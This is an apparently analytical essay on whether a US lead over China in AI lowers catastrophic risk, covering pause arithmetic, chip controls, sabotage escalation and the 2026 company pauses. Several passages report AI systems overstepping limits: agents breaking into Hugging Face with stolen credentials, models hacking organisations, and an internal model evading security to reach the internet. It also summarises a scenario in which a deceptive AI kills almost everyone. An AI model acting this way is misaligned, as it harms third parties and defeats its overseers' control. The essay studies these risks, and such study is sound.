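*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, describes how a short US lead might raise catastrophic risk. Chinese spies steal a leading American model early in 2027, and by the autumn China is only about two months behind. American researchers find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee carries on because China is so close, and the AI later kills almost everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down, pool their companies' computing power to protect the lead, and build a system they can check. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose both endings, so the scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

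### What a seven-month lead could pay for

Suppose Chinese developers reach each level of capability seven months after American ones, and all the American developers stop improving their models for a while to work on safety. The remaining lead depends on how the Chinese developers make progress.

If Chinese developers work independently and keep their pace while US developers pause, the US lead shrinks by one month for each month of the pause. The lead does not recover afterwards, because both sides then move at the same speed.

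Suppose instead that the Chinese developers only copy, and need seven months to reproduce each American advance. At first they catch up just as quickly, because they are still working through the models the Americans built before the pause. After seven months they have nothing left to copy and stop. When the Americans start again, each new advance again takes seven months to copy, so the old lead returns.

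| Length of pause | Lead at the end, independent follower | Lead at the end, copying follower | Lead seven months after work resumes, copying follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 7 months |
| Three months | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| One year | China leads by 5 months | None | 7 months |

As long as a US pause is shorter than the US lead, nobody can tell from the gap alone whether Chinese developers can only copy American work or can also advance on their own. Their ability probably lies somewhere in between. ChinaTalk's guess that they would lag by 13 to 14 months without American work to follow still implies substantial independent progress. If they could move at half the American pace once they had nothing left to copy, a year-long pause would put them 2.5 months ahead.

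If American companies kept building new models but let no outsider use them for three months, a follower that trains on their models' outputs would have nothing new to copy, and the US lead would temporarily widen to as much as ten months. But the risky work would continue inside the companies.

By the same calculation, the H200s that reached Chinese buyers by late 2026 shortened the US lead by at most about 12 days, which is less than one two-week pause, while sales up to the full American cap could have shortened it by three months. With the lead that Anthropic wants, the US could pause for a year and still be level with an independent follower at worst, or a year ahead at best.

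The US lead over China is seven months, however, and the gap between the leading American companies can be much shorter. A company that paused alone could lose its place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. A long pause therefore needs an agreement among American companies or a US government order.

Theft could erase the US lead even without a pause. A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected to Amodei's unipolar world because China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. The post allowed that they might lack the computing power to run them on a large scale, so chip policy would still matter after a theft. If the US has roughly 11.7 times as much compute as China and both give the same share of it to a stolen model, China could run about 850 copies for every 10,000 in the US. The US would lose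 its lead in models but keep most of its advantage in using them.

### Whether the leader would stop

This argument assumes that the leader wants to use its lead to improve safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that Aschenbrenner took this for granted. The Trump administration said it wanted "global AI dominance", and in their view it showed little concern about whether superintelligent AI (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would have safe goals. Critics of AI regulation, including the administration, also warned that rules would make the US lose ground to competitors. They said this while the US was months ahead, and it is unclear how long a lead would have satisfied them.

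Supporters of a lead can answer that the same officials would be even less willing to slow down if China were level with the US. That seems right, but it shows only that a lead makes a pause easier. Anthropic also gave a reason to doubt that a pause would follow. It expected AI to help build its own successors, so that an early advantage would compound, and a company that believes this stands to lose a lot from each month of delay.

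Officials might knowingly tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper contrasts this with the first atomic test, which went ahead after calculations put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below three in a million, the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton.

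### The pace at the frontier

Another possibility is that the risk of losing control of AI depends little on the gap between the two countries and mostly on how quickly the best AI improves compared with the methods for controlling it. Even with a seven-month gap, both countries could be improving AI faster than they learn to control it.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Safeguards would have to improve at the same rate, and nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. They thought losing control would be highly likely if people started such a process at full speed with the best existing safeguards.

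Under those conditions, an American leader might begin seven months ahead and improve its AI at ten times the normal pace for three months, while China continues at the normal pace. The Americans would gain 30 months of progress and the Chinese three, so the lead would grow to 34 months. The Americans could then stop for almost three years, but they would already have gone through the most dangerous stage in three months, with hardly any time to test what they were building. In this case, going fast produces Amodei's durable advantage, but Aschenbrenner's time for safety work becomes available only afterwards.

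Chip controls could even raise catastrophic risk slightly. While chip factories are at full capacity, most new chips that China doesn't get go to American companies, which speeds up the leader, though this effect would have been small for the H200.

The size of the lead also affects the pace of development, though, because much of the pressure to hurry comes from competition, and a distant follower exerts less of it. The follower can also cause a disaster itself, as in some formal models of races. Slowing it down would leave fewer developers in a position to lose control of a very powerful system at any given time. This matters more if the follower is careless. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Others may have run tests without publishing them, so the figure is better evidence about openness than about care.

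### A rival that will not accept being behind

A long US lead might frighten China into attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A country that built a superintelligent AI could dominate the others if it kept control of the system, and everybody might die if it lost control, so other countries would have reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

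Their ladder of hostile steps begins with spying on a rival's developers. The next step is secret sabotage, in which an insider corrupts the training data or hackers make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The later steps, in order, are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the buildings, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Putting a very large data centre underground would not solve the problem, because it could take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could interfere during construction. As a precedent, they cite the US, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

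Hendrycks and colleagues thought this standoff could make the world safer, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start a reckless project. They proposed that countries agree on what each step means, put data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They wanted to deter attempts at monopoly while keeping the US competitive in chips and weapons. But they did not say how many months of lead would count as a large disadvantage. Controls that worked as well as Anthropic hopes would bring the US closer to a lead of that size.

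*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a related difficulty for anyone who wants to race and also stay safe. It starts from racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If spies can steal the results, racing gains little because the rival keeps up, but if they can't, the rival has a reason to attack before the project is finished.

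They saw only three ways the leader could avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to race against it. The leader might hide its progress, but that is hard when a project needs so much electricity and so many chips and researchers. Or the rival might think it has a good chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety. A lead long enough for a careful pause would therefore be long enough to provoke an attack.

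This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about military advantage. Katzke and Futerman say it holds only if superintelligence brings a sudden leap in military power and overcomes nuclear deterrence. If AI improves gradually, the follower can keep up well enough to defend itself. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of staying ahead in technology generally, which they think need not include such a race. Chip export controls could be part of either policy, and China has to guess which.

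Rendall and colleagues doubted that a nuclear power would attack another over AI. Officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over software that looks harmless. They did not rule it out, because the US had risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and tension over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could make a crisis worse. A close race can also lead to war, because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles by satellite, so two rivals could each believe they were stronger. A clear lead might prevent that mistake.

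China's behaviour up to late 2026 fits the doubters' view better. It responded to the controls by limiting rare earth exports, putting pressure on Nvidia and supporting its own chipmakers. It also kept out H200s that would have narrowed the compute gap, which would be strange if it expected the US to have a decisive weapon within a year or two. China's behaviour could change if AI advances quickly or if the US government openly says it is seeking a monopoly.

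### Whether China is racing

Much of the case for a large lead assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, who concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in it, and that China's public statements and actions did not obviously suggest it was racing. They also took the repeated loosening of US chip controls, including the H200 sales, as a sign that Washington had not consistently been racing either.

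Anthropic cites evidence to the contrary. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its armed forces have bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. But a government can do this to strengthen its economy and army, without betting on superintelligence. China could also have secret programmes that its public statements would not reveal. The evidence therefore supports calling China a serious competitor in AI, but it is of little help in judging whether China would accept a much greater risk of losing control of AI to finish first.

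The difference matters because an American dash for superintelligence could create the race it was meant to win. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but prefers to race if the other races. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two numbers the wrong way round for the dilemma they describe.) If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

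10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/9.

With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a government that is more than 11 percent confident its rival will also show restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent. The payoffs are invented, and someone who thinks superintelligence is easy to control and losing would be unbearable would choose numbers that favor racing.

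Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the US thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it first if the US does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the US should build. Their example leaves out war. If the project also carried more than an 11 percent chance of provoking a catastrophic war, the total risk would be higher than 20 percent and the US should hold back. American restraint might also lower the 20 percent chance of China building first, since China would have less reason to hurry.

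Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise used a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and proposed that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues had rejected a voluntary halt because they thought that armies would want the AI abilities that were supposed to trigger it, and that without a way to check compliance each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

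A lead may or may not help to secure such an agreement. The leader has more to offer and can stop at less risk, but the follower may fear that a halt would make its inferiority permanent, which gives it a reason to refuse until it has caught up. A country can share safety research without waiting for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the US shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons, and the same would be true of AI.

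### Keeping dangerous AI in fewer hands

The advantage of a lead is clearer for misuse. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users, but this helps only until somebody publishes the parameters of an equally capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that publicly releasing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use them.

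Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, although Anthropic sees signs that they have begun keeping their strongest ones private. If the best Chinese models are open and trail American ones by seven months, the public gets each dangerous ability about seven months after American companies do. Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models.

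Commey examined what such a delay is worth. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compared different groups that might want a powerful model. Well-resourced attackers, such as governments and large criminal gangs, can steal a model, distil it or use a foreign substitute. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, its chance of still having none after t years is

e^(−λt).

Publishing a model helps a group only if the group still lacks a substitute. Commey set λ at 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software. After one year, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so publication would help the defenders more. People who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get have almost no substitutes, so they get nearly the full benefit of publication.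 Keeping models private therefore does more to stop these amateurs than to stop well-resourced attackers.

A lead can also give defenders a head start. An American company can let trusted partners use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic says that after it gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security faults in a month than in the whole of 2025. Commey's formula for the chance that defenders finish before both the attackers' substitute and public release is

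μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the defenders' speed, λ the attackers' rate of finding a substitute and τ the length of the head start in years. One can use the formula to compare leads, treating the head start as the time until an equally good Chinese model becomes public. The table keeps λ at 0.95.

| Lead | Defenders need about five months on average | Defenders need two years on average |
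|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 10% |
| 7 months | 63% | 20% |
| 18 months | 72% | 31% |

Software repairs might resemble the faster case and new vaccines the slower one. In the faster case, most of the benefit comes in the first seven months, and even an endless lead would not raise the chance above 73 percent, because well-resourced attackers have other ways to get the capability. Slow defences gain relatively more from a longer lead. Commey's rates are illustrative rather than measured, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages.

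A lead only postpones misuse, because every capability eventually reaches the follower and perhaps the public. It gives no protection if American companies publish equally capable models themselves. If a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers towards open-weight models, chip controls could delay their progress while making them more likely to release the resulting capabilities to the public.

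Having fewer competitors also gives more power to those that remain. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a country with sole control of superintelligence could use it for surveillance and create a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. Anthropic treats this risk as a reason to keep China behind, citing the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang. Katzke and Futerman argued that an American victory could also endanger democracy, because an AI strong enough to defeat other countries' armies would give the few people in control of it a decisive advantage over the rest of the US and make a coup easier. A race would increase the danger because the project would have to be quick and secret, with little oversight from Congress or the public.

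Anthropic's point about China is still strong, because American courts, elections and newspapers give people ways to resist that people in China lack. Those institutions would need to know about the project and have time to act. A long lead could give them that time, but it would also remove foreign competitors as a check on whoever controlled the system.

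## How US and Chinese developers and governments used the time in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic several times stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work for safety reasons. Supporters of a large US lead expect companies that are ahead to do this, so the pauses are some evidence for their view. The strength of that evidence depends on whether Chinese or American rivals mattered more to the two companies. Chinese developers were about seven months behind, but the leading American companies were often much closer to each other.

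### Anthropic's lead condition

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more powerful. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

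This resembles the 2013 race model, in which the leader is only as careful as its margin over the closest rival allows, whatever country that rival is in. According to Semafor, Anthropic's condition also applies to competitors outside China. An American company one month behind, which chip export controls do not restrict, could therefore be reason enough not to pause, even if every Chinese developer were two years behind.

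Any company can defend the condition by arguing that it is careful, and that stopping would not improve safety if careless companies overtook it. If they all reason this way, none will pause until one is far ahead.

### Pauses after accidents

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Nine days later Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May.

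OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic said on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks and had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

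In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, Axios reported (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

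The reported reasons for all these steps concerned the companies' own models and security, not competition with China, so the steps are weak evidence about leads. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its position in the race.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's next step is a better test because no accident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. If the company was still not satisfied in January,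 it would wait longer.

Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better software for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research on making future models more capable.

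Three days before this announcement, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, so the company that slowed down without an accident was the one in front, as the theory predicts. The delay weakened its position mainly against American rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If "a few months" means three, the delay used up nearly half of a typical lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

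He did cite China in his explanation, as a reason not to stop altogether. He wrote that a halt was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, so this is only weak evidence that a short pause costs less than executives fear.

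The delay was also small beside the speed of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI reports its estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Even if Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks and kept this pace for the rest of a year, it would achieve

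2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

times the previous year's progress. On 29 November, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited AI's improvement of itself for the latest leap in Gemini's abilities. Anthropic spent part of its lead on safety, but the frontier as a whole was still speeding up.

### An extra year or two

The idea of "pacing" AI had spread since July, when employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) took it up in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become more cautious because AI was beginning to help build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

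Amodei said that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. He compared alignment research on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises in them. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If his comparison is right, a month of delay improves safety more now than it did in 2023, and it makes sense to save a lead for the later stages of development.

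He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require government help. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

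A year or two is much longer than a seven-month lead. Qian quotes Amodei himself saying that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments. Amodei therefore wanted that lead to be as large as possible. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also backed measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

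BIS restricted remote access two months later, but it could still license H200s. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei used his second essay, on 30 November, to support the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and a measure called Match in the annual defence bill.

His argument makes chip controls part of a plan for slowing down, which is a better safety case for them than the race alone provides. It also means that each H200 sold to China shortens the time Americans can take, though the few delivered by late 2026 shortened it by less than two weeks.

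### How large a lead is enough

Some people in Washington wanted tighter export controls before any slowdown in AI development. When Qian asked them how large a lead the US would need, none had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. She warned that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

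She argues in part that people give weight to Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Well-known Chinese researchers have gone home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If fears about China do not depend on the size of the measured gap, widening it with chip controls may not reduce them.

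Others thought the US was already far enough ahead to regulate its developers without waiting for an agreement with China. ChinaTalk concluded that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would lose the US a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect. Chinese companies would also find the next steps hard because they are short of chips.

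*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that America's important advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. Parrack reasons that as AI does more of the work, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers, so the US could recover quickly from a slowdown. He lists the failure of export controls among the main objections to his argument. H200 sales up to the full US cap would have reduced the American compute advantage by about a fifth, which would weaken the argument but not defeat it.

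Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thought a lead of this size was far too short. He argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which only an international agreement could provide. He wanted the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would have the US resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as it could without losing while working to slow China down.

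Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If it needs another year or two of work, a longer lead could provide much of that time, and chip controls are valuable. If it needs a decade, no plausible chip policy would provide enough time, and one that angers Beijing might do harm by making an agreement less likely.

### Trump and the brakes

Trump rejected any slowdown. In September he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His main reason was China. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*, citing Reuters, that he said the US was ahead and had to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Some critics of Amodei agreed with Trump, including Leavy (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the president's instincts were correct.

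Evaluators put the US months ahead of China throughout 2026, and Trump used the lead as an argument for keeping up the pace. This counts against the claim that a government will use the time a lead gives it to work on safety. It doesn't follow that a longer lead would have changed his mind, or that he would have been more cautious if China had been level. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary company decisions, and Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that pausing hurt their competitive position.

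A change of policy could come from Congress instead. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Amodei was asking for a federal law that would set a minimum standard and let states go further. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second. They proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

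### What Chinese developers did meanwhile

Chinese companies kept releasing models. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash by mid-September, between OpenAI's two training pauses, and Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November. KTVU's timeline of incidents and pauses lists four American developers and no Chinese ones. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents, since their models were weaker at hacking, or they may have disclosed fewer. If any Chinese company paused training for safety, it did not become widely known.

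The American pauses did not obviously help Chinese developers catch up, since the gap seemed to be widening in late November. It is too early to be sure, because a training pause affects models that come out months later.

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, described in a post the pressure he works under. He writes kernels, the small programs that make a chip do its calculations efficiently, and he expected AI to match him within six months or a year. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he kept working because he thought slowing down would achieve nothing while other companies' models advanced. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote.

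Liu also said he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that the best models should be open and cheap for everyone. Anthropic similarly argues that China should not control the most advanced AI. Liu saw an American company's lead as a reason to hurry. His blog post went viral in China, but it is one engineer's view and doesn't show what DeepSeek's managers or the government think.

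China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", in remarks Stan took from the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Their complaint has some force, because the plan's third step needs China's agreement and its measures for widening the lead give China a reason to refuse.

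### The AI dialogue and the Shenzhen guardrails

The two governments had meanwhile begun to talk about AI risk. When Xi visited Washington in late September, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI and was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, to keep accidents from becoming security crises. By mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and the governments still communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks in Shenzhen would cover ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced AI.

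After the meeting of 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must always take part in launching a major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

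The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a news aggregator, in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), so Trump's own words are a safer guide. The Chinese side confirmed the general aim. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). But neither government explained how it would monitor the military agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to settle what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do.

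Even so, the guardrails were a change for Trump, who had opposed regulation on the grounds that it would help China. He joked that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". On the day of the summit he had opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A deal between the US and China is compatible with that position, but it would exclude other countries.

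### Whether chip policy helped the talks

Trump seems to have thought that tighter chip controls would hurt his talks with Xi. Asked on 16 November about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which reports the remark, says he had put off tougher limits. The Commerce Department nevertheless issued its remote-access rule that day. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but Xi still met Trump on 19 November and discussed AI risks with him. According to CNA, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips.

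Looser controls don't seem to have led to cooperation either. The US approved H200 sales nine months before the September dialogue, and Beijing kept most of the chips out, so the approval can hardly have been a valuable concession. The US took a quarter of the revenue and asked for nothing on safety, whereas the leader gets a promise of restraint in the bargain Stafford and Trager modelled.

The dialogue began under loose controls and continued after they were suddenly tightened, which suggests that chip policy had little effect on talks this modest. A hotline and a rule about human involvement in military decisions required neither side to give up any progress in AI, and both want to avoid an accidental war. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said American companies had to keep their lead.

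Chips would matter much more to an agreement to slow AI development. China would have to accept being behind the US, perhaps for years, and trust American companies that were lobbying to keep it there. The agreement would also need checks on data centres in both countries, and Beijing had already treated the idea of location tracking in Nvidia's chips as a security threat. The US could still offer chips in negotiations. At his briefing after the summit, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he added that China would then make its own. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he also suggested exports of advanced chips had been "destructive" and had let other countries catch up. He did not link either position to the guardrails he had just announced.
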